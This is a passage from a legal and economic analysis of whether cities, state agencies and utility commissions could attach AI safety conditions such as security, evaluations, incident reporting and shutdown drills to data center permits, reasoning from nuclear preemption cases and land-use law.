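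In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit examined whether closing the reactor would serve Vermont's stated goals of more renewable energy and cheaper power. Vermont Yankee sold its power on a regional wholesale market, so Vermont's utilities could already buy from wind farms or cheaper plants, and closing the reactor would not have given them any new choices. California's customers in 1983, by contrast, had depended on their local utility and would have paid for its mistakes.

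The judges then turned to the legislative record, which included many hours of audio recordings that the trial judge had reviewed. When a committee chair learned that the state could not regulate on the basis of radiation safety, the chair replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." An official advised one representative to present a question as an "aesthetic issue". Another legislator praised colleagues for having "sanitized" the bill's findings. The appeals court ruled that safety was the legislature's main purpose and that federal law displaced the key provisions of both acts.

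Vermont had also put safety terms in a side agreement. In 2005 Entergy promised to keep its spent fuel storage pad at least 100 feet from the floodplain, space the casks so workers could reach each one, monitor their temperature and radiation, and study whether a nearby riverbank might collapse. The NRC had not required such a thorough flood study. Entergy also agreed not to argue that federal law displaced the state board's authority. The judges treated this waiver as further evidence of the legislature's motives, and noted that another appeals court had held that a company cannot waive preemption at all. They did not decide that question or strike down the agreement. This is one of the few cases in which a state obtained physical safety measures at a nuclear site, and Vermont did so by bargaining with a company that wanted something from the state.

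Vermont won one point on appeal, when the court lifted the trial judge's order barring the state from making approval depend on cheap electricity for Vermont's utilities. Judge Susan Carney joined the main appeals ruling "reluctantly", doubting that Congress had intended such a result, according to VermontBiz's *State loses appeal on right to close Vermont Yankee*. Two weeks after the decision, Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway because cheap natural gas had driven down power prices. The reactor shut permanently in December 2014.

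### Virginia's uranium ban

Six years later the Supreme Court considered a state ban whose safety purpose nobody seriously disputed at that stage of the case. Virginia had prohibited uranium mining in the early 1980s, soon after the discovery of the country's largest known deposit, 119 million pounds of ore at Coles Hill. The federal government does not regulate uranium mining on private land, but it does regulate milling the ore and storing the radioactive sand left over, known as tailings. A company that wanted to mine the deposit sued, claiming that Virginia had banned mining to prevent the milling and the storage of tailings. Virginia accepted that claim as true for the purposes of its motion to dismiss.

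The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but no opinion won a majority.

| Opinion | On Virginia's ban | On a state's motives |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, with Thomas and Kavanaugh | Stands, because Congress left mining to the states | Judges should generally ask what a state did, not why; a law close to core federal powers, such as one on building reactors, may be different |
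| Ginsburg, with Sotomayor and Kagan | Stands, whatever Virginia's reason | Motive is a proper question when a state regulates an activity that the NRC also regulates |
| Roberts, with Breyer and Alito, dissenting | Should fall, unless Virginia shows another reason | Judges must look for the purpose, or states will evade federal law by relabeling |

Justice Gorsuch also objected to the search for motive on practical grounds. He warned that lawyers would want to question legislators under oath, and that legislators would respond by working in secret. The Vermont recordings give this argument some support, since officials there had coached one another on what not to say. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, took the opposite lesson from cases like Vermont's. He wrote that if courts stopped asking about purpose, a state could block nuclear development freely as long as it was not "boneheaded enough"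 to write its real reason into the law.

Because no opinion had a majority, Heflin concludes that *Pacific Gas* is still the controlling precedent on when judges should examine a legislature's intent. Hammond (2019), in *Opinion Analysis*, likewise found that the decision did not clearly settle the role of a state's purpose.

The Vermont and Virginia rulings can be reconciled. Vermont had taken control of whether a federally licensed reactor could run, so its motive mattered. Virginia had regulated an activity that Congress left to the states, so six justices saw no need to ask about its motive. A permit whose stated purpose is not its real one is therefore at risk mainly when federal law reserves the activity it governs to the federal government. In that case, a hearing transcript or an email that reveals the true purpose may be enough to defeat the permit. If federal law leaves the activity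 to the states, officials probably gain little from hiding their reasons. Cities should expect the same treatment, because courts apply the same preemption rules to local ordinances as to state laws.

A state that gives a false reason for using a permit also limits what it can require. Vermont's legislators could not tell Entergy to improve the reactor without admitting that they were regulating its safety. They could only vote on whether the plant stayed open, even if they would have accepted a safer one.

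### Nevada's refusal of water

Nevada used its control of water to oppose a federal project it had no power to license. In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as a permanent storage site for the nation's high-level nuclear waste. Nevada's legislature responded in 1989 by banning the storage of such waste in the state, and state officials stopped processing the department's environmental permits. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that federal law overrode the state's attempted veto.

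The state then granted temporary water permits so the department could study the site, but a working repository would need a permanent supply. In 1997 the department applied for 430 acre-feet of groundwater a year, or about 140 million gallons. Nevada law requires the state engineer, who allocates the state's water, to reject any use that threatens the public interest. In February 2000 the engineer refused the application on that ground, citing the 1989 law against storing the waste.

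The federal government sued. A trial judge declined to hear the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2001. The temporary permits expired in April 2002, after which the department relied on stored water and limited supplies. In 2003 the state engineer refused the water a second time. In 2006 the department asked Congress to override the state's decision, but the bill did not pass. The next year a federal judge declined to let the department keep using Nevada's water for test drilling over the state engineer's objection. No court issued a final ruling on whether Nevada could refuse water for the repository.

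The refusal slowed and complicated the work but didn't stop it, and the department applied to the NRC for a construction licence in 2008. Political opposition did more damage to the project. President Obama had campaigned against the site, and Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate. The administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project soon afterward. The NRC's staff finished reviewing the application in early 2015 and found that the design met nearly all the safety requirements, but they recommended against authorizing construction, partly because the department did not hold the necessary land and water rights.

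Nevada's success also helped keep the California moratorium in force, because that law lasts until the country has an approved way to dispose of its nuclear waste. The Second Circuit observed that by 2013 the United States did not have even a prospective site for a repository. Spent fuel has stayed in pools and casks at reactors around the country, and Nevada's refusal did nothing to make that storage safer.

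### What the surviving grounds could buy

Minnesota tried to make a company release less radiation and lost in court. New York City and Vermont also lost, after judges found that their real concern was radiation. California's moratorium on new reactors, justified on economic grounds, survived, as did Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Nevada was still refusing water for a nuclear waste repository when the project's funding ended. State water certificates and permits also gave New York and New Jersey much of their leverage at Indian Point and Oyster Creek. These successes ended with a reactor, mine or repository not being built, or a plant closing earlier, but none required the owner of a working reactor to reduce the chance of a nuclear accident.

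Under the law, state officials who cared about accidents often had to choose between stopping a plant and accepting the NRC's judgment about its safety. An official who may consider only costs can refuse a plant as too expensive but can't order a stronger containment building. A water agency can require cooling towers because they protect fish.

The two partial exceptions came about in other ways. Minnesota's cap probably helped persuade the federal regulator to tighten its own rules, which then applied to every plant. Vermont got its flood study and cask spacing because Entergy needed the state's approval for more storage and signed an agreement. Congress gave one federal agency control of reactor safety but has passed no comparable law for AI models, so a state or city that sets AI safety terms today would face different legal obstacles.

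## Could a city, state agency or utility commission lawfully require AI safety measures?

A state legislature could probably require all five sample conditions today, because Congress has not reserved AI safety for the federal government. A city could probably require guards, emergency plans and the names of the companies behind a project, but not tests of the AI models inside the facility. A utility commission could impose only conditions related to rates or reliable supply. No court appears to have ruled on an AI safety condition in a permit, so these answers rest on cases about check-cashing shops, dams and beach houses. A judge would normally ask whether the official had the power to impose the condition, then whether the condition fit the site, and then whether federal law or the Constitution prohibited it.

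### What a zoning board may consider

A city gets its zoning power from the state. Most state zoning laws are based on a model act that the US Commerce Department published in the 1920s, which let cities regulate land to promote "health, safety, morals, or the general welfare of the community". Those words alone could cover an AI catastrophe, but judges usually read them in light of the act's list of what cities may regulate, mainly the size and placement of buildings and how people use land.

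A city's power to require AI safety measures depends on its state. Home-rule states give cities general power over local affairs. In Virginia, a local government has only the powers that the legislature grants expressly or by clear implication, so Loudoun County would need a statute that covers model testing. California cities have broader powers, but SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulate how those developers manage catastrophic risk.

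New York's highest court decided perhaps the closest case, *Sunrise Check Cashing v. Town of Hempstead*, in 2013. The town had used its zoning code to keep check-cashing shops out of its business districts, and a town lawyer wrote in a memo that the aim was to get young and low-income people to open bank accounts. The court struck down the rule because zoning is for regulating land use, not for acting on a town's opinion of a lawful business. A city that required model evaluations because it worried about AI would probably have a similar record of its motive.

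Cities keep explosives stores and chemical tanks away from houses. An explosives store mainly endangers people nearby, so moving it protects them. If a company trains a dangerous model in the next county instead, the city's residents face the same risk as before. An advocate could argue that training also takes place on a piece of land, but a court would probably see the condition as a rule about software.

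Site security fits much better, because local police and firefighters would have to respond to a break-in by thieves or saboteurs. A board could reasonably ask for fences, guards and a response plan that the police have reviewed. It would have a weaker case for setting encryption standards for the model weights. Any condition also needs evidence in the board's record, and a judge may overturn one that rests only on residents' fears.

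Data center moratoriums raise the same question of purpose. Local governments had enacted more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centers by August 2026, according to reporting cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* Courts generally accept a pause while a city rewrites its zoning code, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of the owners' property. A pause to study AI risks would be harder to defend if the city had no power to regulate those risks afterwards.

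### Air, water and power regulators

A specialist agency has less room than a city to require AI safety measures. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups asked the federal power regulator to ban racial discrimination in hiring by power companies, citing the agency's duty to serve the public interest. The Supreme Court held that this duty did not let the agency pursue the general welfare. The agency could act on discrimination only so far as it affected rates, for example by refusing to let a company charge customers for the cost of losing a discrimination lawsuit. The ruling doesn't bind state courts, but they tend to read their own commissions' powers similarly.

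By that reasoning, a state air agency can regulate turbines very strictly, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states go beyond federal limits on emissions from power plants and factories, but it can't regulate AI models. Water agencies have somewhat more scope. In 1994 the Supreme Court let Washington State require a planned hydroelectric project to leave enough water in a river for salmon, even though the dispute was about the amount of water, not pollution. The state had designated the river for fish, and the condition protected that use. A requirement to test AI models would not protect any use of the water.

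Congress has since narrowed the water route. President Trump signed a large permitting law on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law reduces states' ability to challenge projects over water quality, Liu, Thornton and Stock reported in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (2026). Seventeen state attorneys general had raised this and other objections in November. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to examine their concerns. In a memo on the text that the Senate passed, the firm concluded that states would need stronger evidence for their decisions on water certificates but could still protect the uses they designate for a river. Even if the firm is right, a state that cites harm to fish when its main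 concern is something else, as New York did at Indian Point, will need stronger evidence of that harm.

Utility commissions can already impose some of the measures AI safety advocates want. Under Texas's Senate Bill 6 (2025), new users of 75 megawatts or more must install equipment that lets operators cut their power in a grid emergency. Governor Greg Abbott has also ordered an audit that requires data center projects seeking a grid connection to disclose their ownership structure, power demand and own generation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition*. Texas justifies both measures mainly on grounds of reliability and cost. A commission would probably need a new statute to order the same cutoff because a model was misbehaving. It would also have to contend with the rule that a utility must treat similar customers alike, since a site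 that trains AI models can put the same load on the grid as one that stores video.

FERC has left states much of the authority over large loads. Instead of adopting a proposed national rule, it sent orders to grid operators. In those orders, FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large loads, the studies that precede it and the cost of network upgrades, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026). States still control the terms of retail sales, who may sell power to retail customers, and siting and construction, according also to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). This could change, because FERC kept the rulemaking docket open and did not rule out national action later, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

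### Federal environmental review

The Supreme Court has read the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling, narrowly, though the act's phrase "human environment" seems to include AI risk. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC considered letting the undamaged reactor restart. A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that the agency first had to study the psychological harm of living beside it. In *Metropolitan Edison v. PANE* (1983), the Court ruled unanimously that the act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, which is not itself a physical change. The reactor restarted in 1985, and Microsoft's contract is now bringing it back.

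Suppose a data center needs a federal permit to fill wetlands. The physical changes are the lost wetland, the water the data center draws and the exhaust from its generators. If a model trained there later helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the attack would not follow from any of those changes in the way the Court required.

The Court narrowed review further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah wanted the federal railway regulator to study the extra oil drilling and refining it would encourage. The majority held that agencies need not consider the effects of separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of their reviews. Justice Sotomayor, joined by two others, agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the regulator could not have rejected the railway because of what other companies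 did with the oil. Under either reasoning, an agency issuing a wetlands permit has no duty to study what a tenant's model might do after its release.

Sabotage of the building itself is the AI-related risk most likely to qualify for environmental review. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not refuse outright to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on spent fuel storage at Diablo Canyon. In 2009 another appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to consider the effects of a terrorist attack when renewing Oyster Creek's license. *Seven County* makes the 2006 ruling less useful to challengers.

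Trump sought exemptions for data centers in July 2025, and the reviews are also becoming harder to enforce. The introduced text of the 2026 permitting law, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), described the act requiring the reviews as a procedure that never mandates a particular outcome. The lawyer David Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, warned in a memo that it would cut the time to sue from six years to 150 days and make whatever remained of the review unenforceable (Bookbinder (2026)). Arnold & Porter, however, expected the reviews to remain a meaningful part of agencies' work.

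Some states have their own environmental review laws. New York's goes further than the federal act by requiring agencies to reduce the harms they find where practicable, and it also covers neighborhood character. But it defines the environment as physical conditions, so a state agency would face much the same difficulty with AI models.

### How closely a condition must fit the site

A condition that an official has the power to impose may still fail because it has too little to do with the project. The rule comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars government from taking private property without paying for it. A city that wants a strip of land for a path has to buy it. If nothing limited permit conditions, the city could refuse to let the owner build until the owner gave the strip away. A demand of this kind is called an exaction, and the Supreme Court has set a two-part test for it:

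- **Essential nexus.** The demand must address a problem that the project would cause. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission let a family build a larger beach house only if the public could walk across their beach. It said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but letting people walk along the sand did nothing for the view.
- **Rough proportionality.** The demand must also roughly match the size of the problem. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city wanted a store owner to give up land for a bicycle path because a bigger store would bring more traffic. The city had not shown how much traffic the path would offset.

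*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended the test to demands for money and to cases where an agency refuses a permit because the owner won't agree to its demand. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee on a manufactured home in California. The Court held unanimously that a fee is not exempt from the test just because a legislature, rather than a permit official, set it. The Court left open whether a fee schedule for a whole class of projects must be as precise as a demand made of one owner.

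A city that charged a data center developer for a staff of model evaluators would therefore face the full test. It would have to show that the building creates the need for the evaluators and that the charge roughly matches the building's share of the problem. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that share. A fee for extra police patrols would be much easier to defend, since the city could count the patrols.

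It is less clear whether the test governs conditions on conduct. *Koontz* rests on the idea that the government is asking for something it would normally have to pay for. A city can require sprinklers or quieter fans without paying anybody, so the test doesn't obviously cover conditions on how an operator behaves. In 2015 California's supreme court refused to apply it to a San Jose rule requiring developers to sell some new homes below market price, treating the rule as ordinary land-use regulation. Property-rights lawyers argue that a condition can cost an owner as much as a fee, and the US Supreme Court has not settled how far the test goes.

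Requiring outside evaluation could also trigger the two-part test, because evaluators need access to the model and sometimes to the building. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, though a company that gives them to the government knowing its disclosure rules may have no claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking. But it also said that government may require access for inspections as a condition of a permit if the requirement meets the two-part test.

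### What federal law says about state AI rules

AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, which preempted Minnesota's cap on radioactive releases from reactors, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. A state can therefore openly cite AI safety as its reason for a requirement, while Vermont's legislators could not cite radiation safety.

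Congress has considered several proposals to change this. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI rules, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, said in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* that it would also have blocked local limits on data centers. That reading is debatable, because the text concerned AI models and systems, not buildings. The ban would much more clearly have covered a permit condition about testing models.

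President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, put some of their broadband money at risk, and directed officials to draft a bill that would override state AI laws. The reported exception for data centers concerns only that bill, which under the order should not displace otherwise lawful state laws on "data center infrastructure", apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. The exception therefore gives cities no new power and does not stop the task force from challenging a permit condition.

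In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but leave them their zoning laws and their say over where AI infrastructure goes. An AI safety condition in a zoning permit would use a power that states would keep to do something they could no longer do. If Congress adopted the recommendations, a court would probably look at what the condition required, and strike down a demand for model tests but leave a rule about fences alone.

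Two drafts from 2026 would have a similar effect. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal to override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The proposal would override laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Senate version would resemble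 the Atomic Energy Act, with strong federal control and little role for the states. Many people who want AI safety terms in permits also want a federal power to block unsafe models, but a law that grants it may prevent permits from being used this way.

Federal officials have done less to override local decisions about where data centers go. Liu and colleagues report that the December 2026 permitting law speeds up federal approvals, but most data centers stand on private land and need state and local permission, which the law mostly leaves alone. A state can override its own cities, as several have done to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to do this for data centers because voters dislike them so much.

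A developer can also try to avoid local permits by building on federal land. In a 1987 case about a mine in a California national forest, the Supreme Court let the state require an environmental permit, but assumed that federal law might override state land use planning there. A city's conditional use permit might therefore not bind a data center on an Energy Department site.

### Interstate commerce and free speech

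A company could argue that one town shouldn't set rules for a product used across the country. The Constitution limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, and Trump's order told the Justice Department task force to use that argument. The Supreme Court weakened it in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The ban applied wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states, but the Court refused to strike it down merely because it changed how farmers elsewhere raised pigs. Six justices would still let courts weigh a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits, so a challenger could try that argument against a city. The city would have to describe its local benefit, but its residents would get the same benefit from model testing that everyone else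 gets.

Developers also argue that rules aimed only at data centers are discriminatory. The AI Now Institute suggests avoiding this objection by writing the rules for a wider class, such as "large-load customers". That may help with rules on water and electricity, but it won't help with model evaluations. The wider class would include steel mills, which have no AI models to evaluate, so the rule would still single out AI.

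Free speech law matters most for rules on disclosure and model release. Governments routinely require companies to report plain facts such as emissions or accidents, and courts are fairly tolerant of this. They are stricter when a company must publish opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked most of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. By analogy, a city would probably be on safer legal ground asking how many chips a site will hold than making a developer publish its views on the danger of its models.

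Developers could also challenge a rule that no one may release a model until evaluators have approved it as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, which courts seldom allow. Courts have treated source code as a form of speech since at least 2000, when a federal appeals court said so in a case about encryption software. The argument is probably strongest for developers who publish their weights for others to study. It's weaker where the government treats the model as a product, and courts have yet to decide which view is right.

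### The five conditions under four kinds of authority

The table applies these tests to a city issuing a conditional use permit, a state legislature passing a siting law, a utility commission acting under ordinary utility statutes, and a federal agency leasing its own land. The judgments are estimates of how a court would rule under the law as of early December 2026.

| Condition | City | State siting law | Utility commission | Federal landlord |
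|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and model-weight security | Likely for guards, fences and police plans; doubtful for protecting weights | Likely, since a legislature can regulate both | Only for equipment that could affect the grid | Likely, since the government is protecting its own land |
| Disclosure of developer and computing capacity | Likely for names and power demand; capacity if tied to power or water use | Likely, because these are plain facts | Likely for names and demand; doubtful for chips | Likely, as an ordinary lease term |
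| Outside evaluation before release | Unlikely, because it regulates software; barred by state law in California | Possible, but open to a free speech challenge if it can block release | Unlikely, because it has no tie to rates or reliability | Possible by contract, with some free speech risk |
| Incident reporting | Likely for fires and break-ins; doubtful for a model's behavior | Likely; California already requires it of developers | Likely for outages and grid security | Likely |
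| Tested shutdown on order | Likely for cutting power in a fire; doubtful for a misbehaving model | Likely, with fair procedures for the operator | Likely for grid emergencies only | Likely, if the lease spells out who may give the order |

A state legislature is in a stronger legal position than a city mainly because it doesn't need another body's permission to legislate on a subject. It could also give a siting board or utility commission the authority they are assumed to lack in the table. Preemption by Congress would change the state column the most, especially for evaluations.

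As a landlord, the federal government has wide freedom over lease terms, which Executive Order 14141 relied on. Still, an agency can lease land only under statutes that authorize it, and should settle its terms at the start. The new permitting law restricts agencies from changing or revoking certain federal permits in ways that interfere with a project's construction or normal operation. Bookbinder, writing about an earlier version, believed this would make a project's permit terms permanent. Arnold & Porter pointed to an exemption for action under any applicable law or regulation, which in the firm's view would let a later safety law apply to existing projects. Bookbinder and the firm were reading somewhat different texts, and no court has interpreted either.

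### Agreements instead of orders

Cities can sometimes get by contract what they could not legally require. California and some other states authorize development agreements, in which a city promises not to change the rules for a project while the developer builds it, and the developer offers benefits in return. Courts are less likely to apply the two-part test to a promise a developer made freely. A federal appeals court took that view in 1991, in a dispute over a settlement that allowed a development at Lake Tahoe.

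An agreement can still raise legal problems. Many states forbid a city to trade its zoning vote for a promise, so officials must also judge the rezoning on its merits. A developer who signs because the city threatened an unlawful refusal may later be able to argue that the agreement was not voluntary. The legally safest AI terms are probably those that are inexpensive to meet and easy to check, such as naming the developer's tenants, letting the fire service drill at the site, or sending the city the incident reports that the developer already files with the state.

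A city has more freedom to attach conditions to tax abatements. No company has a right to a tax break, so New Albany could in principle have asked for a security audit along with scholarships and stormwater work. State abatement laws usually focus on investment and jobs, so a city would have to check that its statute allows other terms. The Constitution also limits the terms a city can set. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the federal government could not require health groups to adopt an official opinion as a condition of funding, and a tax deal that required a company to endorse a statement about AI risk might be unconstitutional for the same reason.

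A city that owns the land, or sells the electricity through its own utility, can also act as a business. This could matter a lot if Congress overrides state AI laws, because federal law often lets a government choose its own contract terms when it acts as an ordinary owner or buyer would. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1993 for a labor agreement on the cleanup of Boston Harbor. In 1986 it had ruled against Wisconsin, which refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. A city landlord's rule about who may enter a server hall would resemble the Boston case, while a refusal to rent to any company whose models failed the city's tests would be closer to the Wisconsin case.

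Community benefits agreements are contracts between a developer and local groups, usually about jobs, housing or parks. Since no government is a party, most of the limits in this section don't apply, and an agreement could require outside evaluation of models if the developer consented. The groups have to enforce the agreement themselves, which takes lawyers and money. The AI Now Institute recommends that cities require developers to commit to such an agreement as a permit condition where affected communities ask for one, but that would be a government demand, so the limits could apply again.

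Developers currently have reasons to bargain. Community opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers worth about $198 billion in the first half of 2026, by a count that Liu and colleagues cite. Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about its planned projects. The economist Jacob Hochard told Liu and colleagues to expect more generous offers, such as paved roads, a new school or hospital improvements.

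### Requiring compliance with a state AI law

A permit could require the operator to obey the state's law on frontier AI. Permits commonly require holders to comply with all applicable laws, and a city that added this condition would not have to write standards or hire anyone to judge a model. The condition would mainly add a penalty, since a breach of state law could then put the permit at risk.

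California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those earning over $500 million a year. These larger developers must follow their published safety frameworks, which must explain how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators before releasing a new model, but they don't have to use any. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require a shutdown capability or disclosure of how much computing power a site holds. A permit condition requiring compliance with SB 53 would therefore cover incident reporting well, security in part, and the other three sample conditions hardly at all.

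In California the condition might not survive. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which run up to $1 million per violation, and the law overrides local rules on the same subject. A city could argue that a condition in a single permit is not a local rule, and that it only repeats what the state already requires. The company would answer that the legislature wanted one enforcer, and that a threat to close a data center goes far beyond a fine.

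New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. A New York town could cite the act in a permit, but *Sunrise Check Cashing* would still apply if the town tried to revoke the permit over an incident unrelated to the land. A town in a state with no frontier AI law could copy either statute into its permit conditions, but it would then be writing its own AI rule and would need authority to do so.

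## Would site permits bind an AI developer as licences bound a utility?

A site permit would bind an AI developer much more loosely than an operating licence bound a utility. By the time a utility needed its last approval, it had usually spent most of its money on a plant that could not move and that contained the whole hazard. An AI developer can often leave before it has spent much, rent computing power from another company, and run a finished model almost anywhere. Once the chips are in place, delay costs an AI developer far more per month than it cost a utility, but by then the officials who still have approvals to grant mostly deal with exhaust, wiring and water.

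### Accept, fight or move

An applicant who dislikes a permit condition can accept it, fight it or move elsewhere. Accepting costs C, the price of complying. Fighting costs D × T, where D is the cost of each month of delay and T is the number of months the fight lasts. Moving costs M, which includes the value of everything the applicant must leave behind. A company that cares only about money accepts when C is the smallest of the three, so an official can't get it to accept a condition that costs more than fighting or moving, whichever is cheaper.

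Suppose a utility has spent $3 billion on a finished reactor and pays 12 percent interest, a plausible rate for the early 1980s. The interest comes to $360 million a year, or $30 million a month, compared with about $40 million a month at Shoreham. The utility must also buy replacement power for its customers. The reactor cannot move, so M is close to the full $3 billion. If opponents can hold up the licence for a year, the utility saves money by accepting any condition that costs less than $360 million. Consumers Power faced a smaller version of this choice at Palisades and built the cooling towers.

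The comparison assumes that someone offers the owner terms it can meet. Suffolk County offered LILCO no such terms, so the company fought. The owners of Indian Point and Oyster Creek agreed to close early rather than build cooling towers.

The 500-megawatt campus again serves as the example of an AI site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. Newer chips raise the cost somewhat. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports Foxconn's figure for Nvidia's latest generation, and *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses $50 billion.

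Halving Epoch AI's figures gives $7 billion for the site and $15 billion for the hardware, which slightly overstates the cost of a campus that draws 500 megawatts in total. The table keeps the 12 percent rate for comparison, though a large technology company can borrow for less. The table also assumes that the developer has spent $20 million on land options, engineering and applications by the zoning hearing.

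| Situation | Money spent | Interest per month | Interest over a 12-month fight | What the owner could take elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished reactor | $3 billion | $30 million | $360 million | Almost nothing |
| AI campus at the zoning hearing | $20 million | $0.2 million | $2.4 million | Nearly the whole project |
| AI campus with buildings and power, no chips | $7 billion | $70 million | $840 million | Its chip orders, and whatever a sale of the buildings brings |
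| AI campus with chips installed | $22 billion | $220 million | $2.6 billion | About $15 billion of chips |

A developer held up at the zoning hearing loses almost nothing in interest, but it does lose time. In one case filed with federal energy regulators, QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months, or almost $14 million a month, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's blog. If the developer of the 500-megawatt campus values time at the same rate, and its next-best site would open six months later, moving would cost about $100 million, including the $20 million already spent. The developer would accept any condition cheaper than that. If the other site would open just as soon, moving would cost only the $20 million.

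Other estimates of the cost of delay are much higher. Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* estimates that each month of delay puts about $150 million of contracted revenue at risk per gigawatt, or $75 million for this campus. Ambition Capital's own estimate of lost lifetime value works out to about $230 million a month at this size. Neither source is especially authoritative, and both have readers who want to hear that building quickly is profitable. But even at the lowest figure, a city could probably ask for guards, incident reports and an annual shutdown drill without driving the developer away, since none of those is likely to cost $100 million.

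A company may still fight a cheap condition, such as model evaluations, because if it accepts them in one county, it can expect other counties to ask for the same. A condition that holds back a new model until evaluators approve it could be very expensive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the leading developers can earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models.

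After the chips arrive, delay costs much more than interest, because the chips lose value whether or not they run. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a large AI data center at $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $350 million a month for 500 megawatts. An idle site would save perhaps $25 million of that in electricity. The monthly total rises to about $540 million if the chips last three years and falls to about $290 million if they last seven. Lost sales could be larger still. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report rents as high as $50 billion a year per gigawatt for computing power that is available quickly, or about $2 billion a month for this campus.

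So a developer with idle chips has at least ten times as much reason to settle each month as the utility in the example. But the developer can also move the chips. If it had them running in another powered building within four months, the move would cost about $1.4 billion in idle time, plus whatever it lost on the old site. Finding that building is the hard part, and Ambition Capital reports that new grid connections in many of the main markets now take four to seven years.

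### Which approvals come late

Intervenors had the most leverage when a hearing delayed a finished plant, and the NRC's combined licence removed that leverage by moving most disputes ahead of construction. Data center permitting already works in much the same way, because the zoning decision, where officials have the most room to bargain, comes first, when the developer has the least to lose.

Four approvals can come after most of the spending on the buildings: the air permit for turbines and generators, the permit to discharge cooling water, the utility's agreement to switch on the power, and the certificate of occupancy. Since developers can now put up the building shell first, the air agency's decision comes later and waiting for it costs more. Renewals of air and discharge permits also come late.

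These late approvals leave little legal room for AI safety terms. An air agency could hold up a $22 billion campus, but only over its turbines. A developer can also protect itself by scheduling the chips to arrive after the last permit, and it has a strong reason to, because idle chips lose value.

Fast construction also leaves less time for a late fight. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. Many reactors took more than 13 years, which left time for new evidence, rules and governors.

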